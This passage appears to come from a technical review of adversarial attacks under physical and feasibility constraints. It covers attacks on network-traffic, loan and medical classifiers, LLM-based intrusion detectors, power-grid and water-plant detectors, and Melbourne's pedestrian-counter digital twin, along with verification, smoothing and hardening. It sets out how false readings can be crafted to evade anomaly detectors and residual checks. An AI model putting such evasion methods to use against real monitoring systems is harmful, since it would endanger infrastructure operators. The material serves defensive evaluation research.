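| Water treatment | Learned | 32.8 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
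| Water distribution | Learned | 1.0 | 25.6 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

PGD's low success rates show how misleading an attack that ignores the rules can be. It almost never produced a valid adversarial example for the network traffic, yet MoEvA2's long search found one for more than 95% of the samples. In four of the five datasets, valid adversarial examples existed for most samples. The table does not include how often PGD fooled the models with invalid samples, so it can't be used to work out how much the rules reduced PGD's success rate.

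For the two water plants, the only rule came from the data. The method looks for a vector $c$ for which $x^T c$ is close to zero on every normal sample $x$. At the junction of three pipes, $c = (1, 1, -1)$ would do, because inflow minus outflow is always close to zero. An altered sample then has to satisfy

$$(x+\delta)^T c \le \text{mean} + \text{standard deviation},$$

with both statistics taken over the normal training samples.

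This is a weak balance test because it limits the imbalance in only one direction. At the junction, readings of 5, 6 and 10 would fail, but 4, 6 and 11 would pass, with one litre per second more flowing out than in. The paper also suggests adding several such relations into a single vector. In a plant with two junctions, an attacker could then create a surplus at one and an equal deficit at the other, and the two would cancel out. The limit is also too tight, because if $x^T c$ were normally distributed, about 16% of genuine samples would exceed it, causing far more false alarms than a plant could tolerate. The success rates for the water plants are therefore weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a plant that tests every balance separately and in both directions.

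The attacks in the table tailor each change to one sample. The paper also tests an attacker who must choose a single change in advance and apply it to every sample, which is more realistic when traffic passes too quickly to optimise a change for each connection. The success rate on new samples then fell to 2.9% for loans, 12.2% for water distribution and 49.6% for water treatment, but was still 58.3% for network traffic and 75.4% for medical devices. An older method limited to linear rules had success rates between 0% and 35%. These tests started from normal samples, so success meant making something harmless look suspicious. This could help an attacker swamp operators with alarms, but it does not show that the same method can hide an intrusion.

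### Features the attacker controls

Rules about valid samples do not specify which parts of a sample an attacker can change. Someone who sends traffic can choose how many bytes to send but not how many the server sends back. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) groups features by how much control the sender has over them. The sender directly controls some, such as the number of packets sent, and can indirectly influence others, such as connection rates, by behaving differently over time. The rest depend on the other computer, the network or the monitoring equipment. Li's attacker may change only the directly controlled features, of which there are 14 to 27 depending on the dataset.

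Li's experiment used five network datasets, including NSL-KDD, and assumed an attacker with no access to the target. The attacker trained a substitute model on similar data, built adversarial examples against it, and tried them on other classifiers. Seven of these were language models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, which received each connection as a line of text and replied with the name of a class. For comparison, Li included LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a conventional neural network.

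The PGD version of the attack fooled the language models on 29% to 69% of the samples they had classified correctly, depending on the dataset, and LightGBM on 7.5% to 48%. These rates are averages over changes of 1% to 50% of each feature's range. The language models failed about seven times as often as LightGBM on one dataset of traffic from connected devices, but LightGBM failed more often on another dataset. The rate for the conventional neural network was mostly below 7%, which Li attributes to a poor match with the substitute model and not to real robustness.

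Some of the language models' errors look more like general instability than a weakness that only a skilled attacker could find. In one test, carefully chosen changes of up to 15% fooled a model on 61% of samples, and random changes of the same size fooled it on 45%. When Li presented the same features to the model in a different text format, random changes worked at least as well as chosen ones.

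Li reports that none of the altered samples violated the constraint, but the constraint only required the attack to leave the other features unchanged. Li acknowledges that the attack could give a connection a fractional number of packets. It could also change the number of bytes sent without adjusting the average packet size, and nothing ensured that the altered traffic would still be harmful. For NSL-KDD, Li found that rounding to whole numbers made no difference for changes of 1%, but reduced the attack's success by 3.6% for changes of 5% and by 22% to 26% for changes of 15% or more.

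Leaving dependent features unchanged can make a sample infeasible, just as raising one inflow reading at the junction without raising the outflow reading does. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme that recalculates the dependent features instead. It separates features that the attacker can change freely, features that follow from others, and features that are fixed or very hard to change. Li's attacker also has fewer options than a real one, who could influence connection rates by sending traffic more slowly. The reported rates could therefore be too high or too low. Since Li ran no attack on all features, they also don't show how much protection comes from limiting the attacker's control.

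### Changes no larger than measurement error

Physicists have a reason to study altered inputs even without an attacker, because their measurements are always slightly wrong. At the Large Hadron Collider, neural networks use these measurements to sort collisions by the particles they produced. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) asked whether errors of a realistic size could change how the networks sort collisions.

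In the group's main example, a network with about 7,000 parameters distinguishes collisions that produced a pair of top quarks from those that produced a pair of W bosons. The data were 100,000 simulated collisions with 12 features each. The group assumed a standard error of 2% for momentum at right angles to the beam and 0.1% for angles, and let the attack move each feature by at most three standard errors. A penalty on large shifts and on distorting any feature's overall distribution discouraged the attack from moving many features in the same direction. These conditions imitate the checks that physicists already use to compare simulations with real data.

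The alterations slightly reduced the share of top-quark events that the network found, from 60.0% to 58.0% at a fixed false-positive rate. Simple thresholds on the number and momentum of particle jets found 39.4% in both the original and altered data, so the network was less stable but still found many more of the events. In tests with larger networks on this task and two others, the alterations changed 2% to 3% of the predictions.

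These samples would be very hard to remove with a validity check. The group trained a second network of the same design to tell altered top-quark events from the originals, and it did no better than chance. A more powerful detector might do better, but any check has to accept ordinary measurement error, and these changes stay within it. The equivalent at the junction would be readings that are out of balance by less than the threshold. Training the first network on a mixture of original and altered events largely removed the difference in its performance on the two.

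The attack could change most features by only a few percent or less, while the attacks on network data could often change them by a third of their range or more. The low success rate therefore does not show that physical rules make networks robust. It is more useful as an estimate of the error that remains when a check has removed all changes larger than noise.

### Why the success rates differ

Attack success under the rules ranges from 0% to nearly 98% in these experiments, and the best evidence for why comes from the loan data. MoEvA2's success there rose from 19.4% to 69.4% when only the search was extended, with the same model, rules and limit on the size of the change. The longer search ran for 625 rounds instead of 300 and created 320 new candidates per round instead of 32, about 20 times as many in total. An evaluator who stopped after the short search would have judged about 81%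 of the samples safe, although at least 69% were vulnerable.

The results of Grini and colleagues also depend heavily on the attack. The same filter, applied to attacks on the same support vector machine, left PGD with a severity of 1.7% and Carlini and Wagner's attack with 25.6%. A filter applied after the attack can't replace an invalid sample with a valid one, so it shows only whether that attack's samples happened to satisfy the rules. The figures of 80% and 82% for invalid samples have the same limitation, because they come from attacks that didn't account for the rules while searching, and an attacker who knows the rules has no reason to search that way.

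An attack that takes the rules into account can still enforce them in a way that limits its search. In early trials, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced their rules at every step and found that the valid region sometimes broke into small, disconnected pieces, so the attack could not move far from its starting point. They took this as a sign that ordinary attacks exaggerate the danger. It could also mean that the search was too restricted, because an attack that is allowed to pass through invalid inputs can reach other pieces. CAPx can do this, and so in principle can MoEvA2, which treats satisfying the rules as one of several objectives. Nobody has run these attacks on the phishing data with the learned rules, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

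Fuller rules could well reduce the success rates in both studies, because the learned rule for the water plants is a single inequality and Li's constraint contains no relations between features. The reduction would apply in practice only to a system that enforces the same rules.

Whether researchers learned the rules or declared them seems to explain less. Both water plants had a learned rule of the same form, yet the long searches succeeded on about 90% of samples from one and 28% from the other. The origin of the rules cannot account for this gap. The cause is unclear because the data and models also differed between the plants.

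Learned rules carry their own risk, because they can include patterns that hold in the data but that an attacker could break. Some of the rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learned match what network experts would write, such as the rule that a connection refused by the receiving computer must have transferred no bytes. Another rule required connections to a certain service that failed during setup to be spread across many destinations. That pattern came almost entirely from attackers scanning the network for available services, and a future attacker could scan differently. An evaluation that enforced this rule would exclude an attack that is possible.

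An operator can enforce such a pattern by rejecting everything that departs from it, but this causes false alarms. Rules that the group learned from the training records alone rejected 0.45% of the unaltered test samples in the phishing data and 1.7% in NSL-KDD. On a network with a million connections a day, 1.7% would mean about 17,000 false alarms daily. The group suggests using rule violations to pick out traffic that deserves attention, and treating a rise in violations as a sign that normal traffic has changed and the rules need updating.

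## What infeasible samples are still good for

An evaluator can avoid writing down feasibility rules by requiring the model to be correct on the whole perturbation set, including its impossible inputs. If $f$ is correct on every input in $B(x)$, then it is also correct on every input in $B(x) \cap S$, for any set $S$. $S$ may be the feasible set, the inputs that a validity check accepts, or the inputs that a particular attacker can produce. The evaluator doesn't need to know which, and the guarantee still holds if an operator switches off the balance test for maintenance.

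This is an advantage because researchers seldom describe the constraints completely. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 53 studies, of which only 13 cover all three parts of a full description: which features can change, what values each may take, and how the features depend on one another. Incomplete or badly specified constraints can let invalid samples through or restrict the attack too much.

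However, the argument needs a proof that no adversarial example exists. An unconstrained attack may fail to find one even when one exists in the feasible region, where a constraint-aware attack would have searched harder.

In some domains, $B(x)$ contains almost no feasible inputs. A language model represents a sentence as a list of numbers. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that a ball around one sentence may not contain any other valid sentence. A proof over such a ball is correct, but the original is the only valid sentence it covers. *NLP Verification* (2024) instead builds the set to be verified from changes to actual sentences.

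### What the wider guarantee costs

A model can be correct on every accepted input in $B(x)$ and still fail on rejected ones. Suppose the pump should stop only when the outflow exceeds 11.8 litres per second, and the model estimates the outflow as twice the total inflow minus the outflow reading. This formula is exactly right whenever the readings balance, so a model trained on genuine data could learn it. For readings in the cube around 4, 6 and 10 that pass the balance test, the estimate never exceeds 11.6 and the pump keeps running. For readings of 5, 6 and 10, which fail the balance test, the estimate is 12 and the pump stops.

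A proof over the whole cube would therefore fail at $\epsilon = 1$, because it would succeed only up to about 0.36. A proof restricted to readings that pass the balance test would succeed up to 1.2. If the system runs the balance test and rejecting a reading does no harm, the whole-cube proof understates the system's robustness by more than a factor of three.

The engineers could retrain the model until the wider proof succeeds, but this may reduce accuracy. The model would have to give the same output for 5, 6 and 10 as for 4, 6 and 10, so it could no longer use an imbalance of this size to detect a burst pipe.

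Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the cost of a wide guarantee on network traffic. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of a sample and returns the most common class. If that class has probability $p > 1/2$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

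$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, for example, $R$ is 0.32. If the copies disagree too much to establish that $p$ exceeds 1/2, the system abstains.

The standard method adds noise to every feature, including those the sender of the traffic cannot set. On one dataset, this made the system abstain on 68% of samples. Adding noise only to the features the sender directly controls reduced the figure to 8%.

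Most of this difference came from training, because Li had trained the classifier with noise on the controllable features only. Against a version trained with noise on every feature, the advantage on that dataset shrank to between 4 and 19 percentage points of certified accuracy, the share of samples with a correct and guaranteed label. Noise on randomly selected features came within 2 points of noise on the controllable ones, on average. So the experiment gives little reason to think that noise in the infeasible directions lowered certified accuracy more than noise in other directions.

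The narrower guarantee is also incomplete because it leaves out features that a sender can influence indirectly. For the controllable features, Li relies on the inclusion argument. The average and the spread of the gaps between packets depend on each other, and the noise does not reflect this. Li notes that the guarantee remains valid but may be smaller than necessary.

### Proofs that include the constraints

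Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, observe that verification tools based on automated reasoning assume that every input is possible. To their knowledge, earlier work on robustness had not accounted for disallowed inputs, such as a record of an elderly person with a young age. They write the usual requirement for an input $v$ and a classifier $\kappa$ as

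$$\forall x:\ \|x - v\|_p \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \kappa(x) = \kappa(v),$$

and add a condition $\xi(x)$, which is true when $x$ satisfies the constraints:

$$\forall x:\ \xi(x) \wedge \|x - v\|_p \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

They also prove that, without constraints, every classifier that assigns real-valued inputs to more than one class must fail the first requirement somewhere. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label has to change at some point, and a tiny alteration near that point is enough to change the output.

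The proof assumes that every point on the line is possible. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a single feature is trained on the values 0, 0.3 and 0.4 for one class and 0.7 and 1 for the other, and it switches class at about 0.695. Lowering the value 0.7 by only about 0.005 is therefore enough to switch its class. But if a sensor could never report a value between 0.4 and 0.7, no change smaller than 0.3 from one possible value to another would switch the class.

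Some later work still allows every input, including *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which concerns the verification of deployed networks. Flinkow and colleagues' method lets engineers specify a region of inputs and a condition the output must satisfy there. This suits controllers whose sensor readings have a physical meaning, such as the distance to another aircraft. However, each constraint sets fixed bounds on a single reading, so the method can express the junction's range test but not its balance law.

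The verification tool Marabou accepts linear relations between inputs, which would include the balance law. Flood, Casadio and colleagues used it on network traffic in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (2025). Their specifications describe, for example, the packet sizes and flags of a properly opened connection, and the verdict the model must give. A proof can fail merely because the model labels an impossible connection, such as one with a negative duration, as malicious. Whenever Marabou produced a counterexample, a person decided whether it could exist and, if not, rewrote the specification to exclude it. Some specifications needed more than 40 rounds of this.

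Constraints can also make a proof slower. Each of the first ten packets in a connection can travel in either direction, which gives 1,024 combinations to check. Restricting the proof to four common patterns reduced the number of checks to 16, but those patterns covered only about 60% of the malicious training data.

The group also trained a model on ordinary small perturbations and proved it robust around each input. On traffic from a different source, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms and is at most 1, was 0.58. Ordinary training gave 0.56, and training on samples that met the specifications gave 0.91 or more. The specifications also state which traffic is malicious, so expert knowledge about the labels probably explains much of this gain.

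Ignoring the constraints can also make a guarantee look stronger than it is. Flood and colleagues tested BARS, a smoothing method designed for intrusion detection, on features that range from 0 to 1. BARS mostly pushed the features below 0, and clipping them back to the valid range left the output unchanged. As a result, BARS reported safe distances far greater than 1.

An evaluator who restricts a proof to a smaller set of inputs must make sure that the set still contains every input that can occur. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) could not ensure this for a system that detects faults in reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. The system converts friction measurements into histograms and feeds them to a neural network, and no available tool could calculate which histograms a sensor error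 might produce. The researchers instead added noise to each recording ten times and verified every histogram with each bin between its lowest and highest values across the ten noisy versions.

That range can include impossible histograms because it bounds each bin separately. It can also miss possible ones, and raising the number of trials from 10 to 100 widened it by about 2%. So a counterexample may be impossible in practice, and a successful proof may not cover every real case.

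### Training on samples that could not exist

Engineers also use adversarial examples to harden a model by training it on altered inputs with their correct labels. This takes many samples, and realistic ones can be hard to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) examined whether unrealistic samples, which are easier to produce, could replace them. They hardened models with one kind or the other, using equal numbers of samples, and then tested the models against realistic attacks.

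For text classification, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes characters and might turn "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker caught 87% of DeepWordBug's successful samples and 7% of TextFooler's. For botnet detection (finding networks of hijacked computers), the group compared PGD with FENCE, Chernikova and Oprea's attack, which recalculates dependent features. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits the program file itself and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

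The table gives the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly. The malware row uses PGD as the unrealistic attack.

| Task and data | No hardening | Unrealistic samples | Realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Text: news | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
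| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

In the botnet tests, PGD protected the models as well as FENCE did and did less harm to performance on unaltered traffic, although none of its samples satisfied the constraints. The perfect scores need some caution because the test used only botnet samples, so a model that classified almost all traffic as botnet would also score 100%. The measure of ordinary performance, how well the model ranks samples, would not by itself reveal this.

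For text, misspelled samples gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that synonyms gave. For malware, the unrealistic samples made almost no difference. Both the constrained and unconstrained versions of MoEvA2 left the malware model slightly worse than before. Using four times as many unrealistic samples did not help with either text or malware.

The comparison favours the realistic samples, because in every row the group tested the model against the same attack that had generated them. Only the text experiments include a second realistic attack, PWWS, which also substitutes synonyms. Training on TextFooler still protected better against PWWS than training on DeepWordBug, but the gap was smaller, with DeepWordBug's misspellings giving between 36% and 56% of TextFooler's improvement. Without a similar test for malware, it is hard to tell how much of AIMED's advantage comes from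 realism and how much from training and testing on the same attack.

### Why some substitutes worked

Dyrmishi and colleagues link success to the direction in which an attack moves a sample, how far it moves it, and which features it changes. Satisfying the written constraints does not explain the results, because all of the constrained MoEvA2 samples for malware satisfied them and gave no protection, while the PGD samples for botnets broke them and protected fully.

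They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks move a sample the same way and 0 when they move it at right angles. In the junction example, changing the readings from 4, 6 and 10 to 5, 6 and 10 breaks the balance, but this change has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the balanced change to 5, 6 and 11. A model trained to withstand the unbalanced change may rely less on the first meter, which also helps against the balanced one. The change to 5, 7 and 9 is at right angles to every balanced change, so training on it teaches the model to tolerate an imbalance but does little against false readings that balance.

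In the botnet tests, the average similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97, and both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent through port 443. For malware, the similarity to AIMED was only 0.39. On average, AIMED moved samples 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program that the model recognised, while the other attacks moved them about 0.02 times that distance or less. MoEvA2 mainly changed the file's byte frequencies, whereas AIMED also changed many features describing the functions a program imports.

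Direction and distance can't be the whole explanation. The two text attacks moved samples in similar directions (similarity of about 0.9) and almost equally far, but the protection was only partial. In two of the botnet datasets, FENCE moved samples about four times as far as PGD, yet PGD protected fully. The group suggests that misspellings cover too little of the space, since they formed tight clusters in the model's internal representation while synonyms spread more widely. The experiments can't separate these causes because they covered only three domains, which also differed in their models and training methods.

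### Choosing between them

How much time infeasible samples save depends on which realistic attack they replace. AIMED took about 45 seconds per sample and PGD took 0.002, so generating 1,500 samples would take about 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD. FENCE took only eight times as long as PGD. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that enforcing constraints added little time to attacks on network data. When that is true, most of the extra work of a realistic attack is having experts write the constraints, and a team that has already done this has little reason to train on infeasible samples.

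When realistic samples take a lot of computation to generate, a small batch is enough to compare their direction, size and altered features with those of unrealistic samples, and to test a model hardened on the unrealistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues advise giving up on unrealistic samples if they don't help at a small scale. Their experiments support this only up to a fourfold increase in the number of samples, but that is probably enough reason not to try generating more as a first remedy.

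An infeasible sample that fools the model in testing causes a wrong output in the deployed system only if the validity check accepts it. When proving robustness, it makes sense to try the whole perturbation set first, since a successful proof covers every input in it, and to add constraints only if the proof fails. Flood and colleagues excluded counterexamples that represented impossible traffic. For a deployed system, the evaluator should exclude only counterexamples that the validity check would reject, because some attackers can write impossible values directly into the model's input.

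## Simulations and recorded data from industrial and urban processes

After discarding the counterexamples that the validity check would reject, an evaluator still needs to know how much harm the rest can do. For a network connection, the harm is usually a wrong label, which either happens or doesn't, but for a power grid or a city's streets it has a size, such as the number of megawatts or pedestrians by which an estimate is wrong. A physical law can then reduce the harm without preventing it, and researchers have tried to measure by how much. They either simulated a process or altered recordings of a real one, so no real pump or valve reacted to a false reading.

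### Early tests on a power grid and a water plant

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *ConAML* that attacking a physical system involves obstacles that altering a photograph does not. The attacker probably controls only some of the sensors and can't see the others' readings. The altered readings must obey physical relations, and the attacker has to produce them before the next sample is due.

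Some false readings pass the residual test, so engineers have proposed adding a neural network that learns to recognise them. Li and colleagues first tested such a network on a standard simulated grid with 46 power-flow measurements, where it was 98.3% accurate before the attack. They then looked for changes that would fool the network and still pass the residual test. They assumed the attacker had no access to the network or to the readings of meters outside the attacker's control. When the attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 meters, the network caught only 14%, 4% and 28% of the false readings, respectively.

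The second test used recordings from a small but fully working water-treatment testbed. Its pipes constrain the readings of the seven flow meters. For example, one flow can never exceed another, and two of the meters must agree to within a small tolerance. The testbed's managers confirmed these relations. Even so, an attacker with the same limited knowledge reduced a neural network's detection rate for false readings to between 1% and 2.3%. However, the false readings were normal ones with random noise added, and noise may be easier to disguise than a change that would damage the plant.

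The physical relations limited how far the attacker moved the readings. An attacker who knew the model and all the readings but obeyed the relations made changes 12% to 41% smaller on the grid and about 75% smaller in the water plant than one who ignored every constraint. These figures do not measure the worst possible damage, because the constrained search stopped as soon as it fooled the network. On the grid with 15 meters, the attacker with limited knowledge even made larger changes than the one who ignored the constraints.

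In 2019, Erba and colleagues proposed a different way of hiding false readings from a detector. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, on normal data and used it to make the readings look normal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues credit Erba's group with showing that realistic manipulation has to satisfy the constraints of the process. They also cite work by Zizzo and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled only some of the variables could still manipulate a detector.

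When Li and colleagues ran the autoencoder method on their grid, the network detected none of the resulting readings, but the residual test would have removed more than 90% of them because they broke the physical relations. On the water data, the network still detected 85% to 88%. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so the exact rates call for some caution. The grid result shows that a neural network can classify readings as normal even when they break a physical law that a simple calculation would check.

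### Flow conservation on Melbourne's streets

An evaluator has to search for the worst case both with and without a physical law to find out how much damage the law prevents. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues did this for the City of Melbourne's pedestrian counters, fixed devices that report hourly totals. They used counts from 2019 to 2024 from the 58 counters that had stayed in one place, reported reliably and lay close enough to a street on the map. The walkable network has 4,013 junctions and 9,842 segments, counting each direction of a street separately. The counters cover only 1.18% of the segments.

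A model known as a digital twin keeps a running estimate of the traffic flow on every street segment, including segments without a counter. It forecasts the next hour's counts and corrects its estimate when the actual counts arrive. A false count can therefore also distort the estimates for nearby streets that have no counter.

As with water at the three-pipe junction, people do not appear or vanish at a street corner. If $\phi_e$ is the flow on segment $e$, then at every junction $n$

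$$\sum_{e \text{ into } n} \phi_e \;-\; \sum_{e \text{ out of } n} \phi_e \;=\; s_n,$$

where $s_n$ is the net number of people who leave the street there, for instance by entering a building or a station. At the pipes, $s_n$ was zero and every pipe had a meter. In Melbourne, most junctions have no counter nearby, so the law cannot test the readings directly. It tests the model's estimates instead.

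$s_n$ is not measured either, so a small neural network estimates it from features such as the number of building entrances and the time of day. The group had to limit the size of these estimates, because otherwise the model could account for any imbalance by adding nonexistent people who enter or leave a building.

The detector adds the gap between the forecast and reported counts to $\lambda$ times the imbalance in the estimated flows, where $\lambda$ is a weight. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. With $\lambda = 0$ the detector ignores the conservation law, and the main results use $\lambda = 10$.

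### The attack margin

The attacker in this experiment controls a given number of counters, knows the model and the threshold, and can make each of those counters report any whole number up to its maximum. The aim is to distort the estimated flows as much as possible without raising an alarm. The damage $I$ is the total change in the estimated flows as a share of the total flow. (A pedestrian whom the attack moves from one street to another counts twice, once where the person is missing and once where the person has been added.) The attack margin is

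$$M = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{with the law}}}{I_{\text{without the law}}}.$$

A margin of 0 means the law prevents no damage, and a margin of 1 means it prevents all of it. The group set a separate threshold for each version of the detector so that both raised false alarms at the same rate, about 1.1% of hours. With a common threshold, one version might look safer only because it raised more alarms.

For the three-pipe junction, suppose the damage is the error in the first inflow reading after one second. The rate limit alone allows an error of 1 litre per second. With the residual test, an attacker who controls only the first inflow meter can cause an error of 0.52, so the margin is 0.48. An attacker who also controls the outflow meter can raise both readings by 1 and pass the test, so the margin is 0.

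The margin declined similarly in Melbourne as more counters were compromised. With one compromised counter, the law cut the damage from 9.4% to 4.3%, a margin of 0.54. With five, the margin was 0.39. With 20, about a third of the total, the law cut the damage from 62.8% to about 51%, a margin of 0.19.

In absolute terms, the law prevented more damage in the larger attack, about 12 percentage points compared with 5, but a city planner could hardly rely on the estimates in either case. The law is more useful against a single faulty or hijacked device.

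Both damage figures come from an approximate search, so the true worst cases could be higher. The group expects a stronger attack to lower the margin, but the margin could move either way. If a better search found 6% damage with the law instead of 4.3%, the margin for one counter would fall to 0.36. If it found 12% damage without the law instead of 9.4%, the margin would rise to 0.64. A fall seems more likely, because the experiments on loan data suggest that a short search under constraints can miss a great deal.

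The result depended on the choice of balance equation. When the group replaced the street map with a graph that links places by distance, whether or not anyone can walk directly between them, the margin with five compromised counters fell from 0.39 to 0.09. The detector still computed an imbalance at each point of this graph, but the imbalance no longer described the movement of people. In effect, the detector required nearby places to have similar flows, which an attacker can satisfy.

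The distance graph still detected simpler attacks almost as well as the street map, so an ordinary detection score would have shown little of the difference between them. The law also had to be used both in training the model and in raising the alarm. Using it for only one of these gave margins of 0.15 and 0.21.

### Why counting directions does not predict the decline

The group also counted the independent ways in which false flows could escape detection. A pattern of false flows has 9,842 numbers, one for each segment. Without the law, a pattern escapes detection if it doesn't change the reading of any uncompromised counter. When one counter is compromised, the other 57 readings must stay the same, which leaves $9{,}842 - 57 = 9{,}785$ independent ways.

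The conservation law removes at most 4,012 of these dimensions, or 41.0%. This is one fewer than the number of junctions, because a false pattern that balances at all junctions but one must also balance at the last. With 20 compromised counters, the law can remove nearly the same share, 40.9%, although the margin has fallen by almost two thirds.

The share is stable because almost none of these dimensions matter to the attacker. With one compromised counter, 9,784 of the 9,785 dimensions change no reading, since they only rearrange flows that produce the same readings. The attacker therefore chooses only one number each hour, or 20 with 20 compromised counters. The damage depends on whether the attacker can use those numbers to imitate a balanced flow.

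According to Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues, the decline occurs because an attacker with a third of the counters can invent a nearly balanced flow across a whole area. An attacker with only one or two counters cannot invent a flow that balances and also changes the estimate much. The group suggests that a city could position new counters to make such flows harder to invent, but it did not test any such layout.

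### Accuracy, delay and false alarms

The law reduced accuracy only slightly. The average error in forecasting genuine counts rose from 54.1 to 54.9 pedestrians an hour, or 1.5%. The share of actual counts within the model's 90% prediction intervals fell from 89.7% to 89.1%. With a much larger weight, $\lambda = 1000$, the model balanced its flows but matched the counts less closely, and a score for its whole predicted distribution was about 50% worse than at $\lambda = 10$.

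These figures cover only streets with counters. To test the model on streets without them, the group withheld ten counters and estimated their counts from the other 48. The error was 23% lower than that of a standard interpolation method, but the advantage disappeared more than four segments away from a counter. The accuracy of the estimates before the attack is therefore unknown for much of the city.

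The law also shortened the time to an alarm for attacks that were not designed to stay below the threshold. In one test, five compromised counters reported numbers that all fit a single false pattern of flows. The median delay was 31 hours with the law and 95 hours without it. CATCH, the strongest published detector in the comparison, took 93 hours.

False alarms make the longer delays hard to interpret. If a detector raises independent false alarms in 1.1% of hours, it will raise one within 63 hours half the time, even if it cannot detect the attack at all. The delay of 31 hours is clearly better than that. Against an attack optimised to evade the detector, the median delay with the law was 64 hours, about what false alarms alone would give, although the detectors without the law typically raised no alarm within a week. The best detector took 79 hours to detect a false bias that grew slowly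 over 30 days.

False alarms can surge without an attacker. The detector's training data excluded March 2020 to October 2021, because pedestrian counts fell about tenfold during the pandemic. When run on this period, the detector raised alarms in 42% of hours in the first month, or about ten a day. The alternatives had higher rates, between 64% and 83%.

The conservation law still holds in a city emptied by a lockdown, but the model's forecasts and its estimates of how many people leave buildings were based on busier times. The counts were unusual but not impossible, and nobody could have told from the counts alone whether the cause was a lockdown or an attack that scaled every reading down.

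The detector recovered after 19 days because its threshold rises when alarms become too frequent; with a fixed threshold, it never recovered. However, the same adjustment could help a patient attacker, since the detector might also stop flagging a lasting falsification. The initial threshold has a related weakness, because the group set it using half a year of data that they had to assume was free of attacks.

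### Limits on one reading at a time

The Melbourne attacker had to avoid an imbalance across the whole network, whereas some other work tests the feasibility of each value separately. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks that predict pressure and flow inside a heat exchanger, as a fast substitute for a slow simulation. The exchanger is representative of designs for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network receives 102 numbers: the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points along the channel.

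The attack could change a few of these numbers, but it had to keep each within one standard deviation of its mean in the training data. The inlet velocity could vary from 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, well inside the operating range of 4 to 5, and the inlet temperature from 275.4 to 309.4 kelvin, inside a range of 263 to 323. Every successful attack that changed a single number also passed a z-score test, which flags values too many standard deviations from the mean. But such tests usually allow two or three standard deviations, so values kept within one could hardly have failed.

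Separate limits do not establish that a set of values can occur together, as the unbalanced readings of 5, 6 and 10 showed at the three-pipe junction. In the heat exchanger, the simulations give every heat profile the shape of half a sine wave,

$$q(z) = q_{\max} \sin(\pi z / H),$$

where $z$ is the distance along a channel of length $H$. The single number $q_{\max}$ therefore fixes all 100 values, and changing one of them alone always breaks the shape. Neighbouring values normally differ by no more than about 3% of the peak, so a check that compared neighbours would catch a large change at one point, even if the new value were ordinary for that point.

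The altered profile could still be physically possible, because the sine wave is an assumption of the simulations and a real wall might heat unevenly. Roy and colleagues state that their altered inputs respect conservation laws, but limits on individual values cannot establish this. Testing energy conservation would require another measurement, such as the outlet temperature, which depends on how much heat the fluid has absorbed.

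By contrast, an operator can run the same exchanger at different inlet velocities. A false reading of 4.7 metres per second instead of 4.5 describes an ordinary operating condition, and no check on these 102 inputs could exclude it. The flow would be different at 4.7, so part of the change in the prediction may be correct for the velocity the network was given. A better network would not remove that part of the error, and the operator would need a second velocity sensor or another measurement that depends on the velocity.

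### From a simulator to a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) covers simple range limits alongside 11 more elaborate anomaly detectors. The study uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 data channels, and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels.

Blakely added disturbances to recordings of normal operation and measured the share of altered samples that each detector flagged. The same program generated the disturbances for both processes and scaled them to each channel's range. At the severity used for the main results, altered values often lie far from normal but never leave the channel's permitted range, which Blakely based mostly on past readings.

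By design, a range alarm catches nothing at that severity. Blakely also tested the alarm on disturbances that could push values outside the range. It raised no false alarms, but it caught only about 11% of the altered samples for a typical disturbance because most values stayed within the limits.

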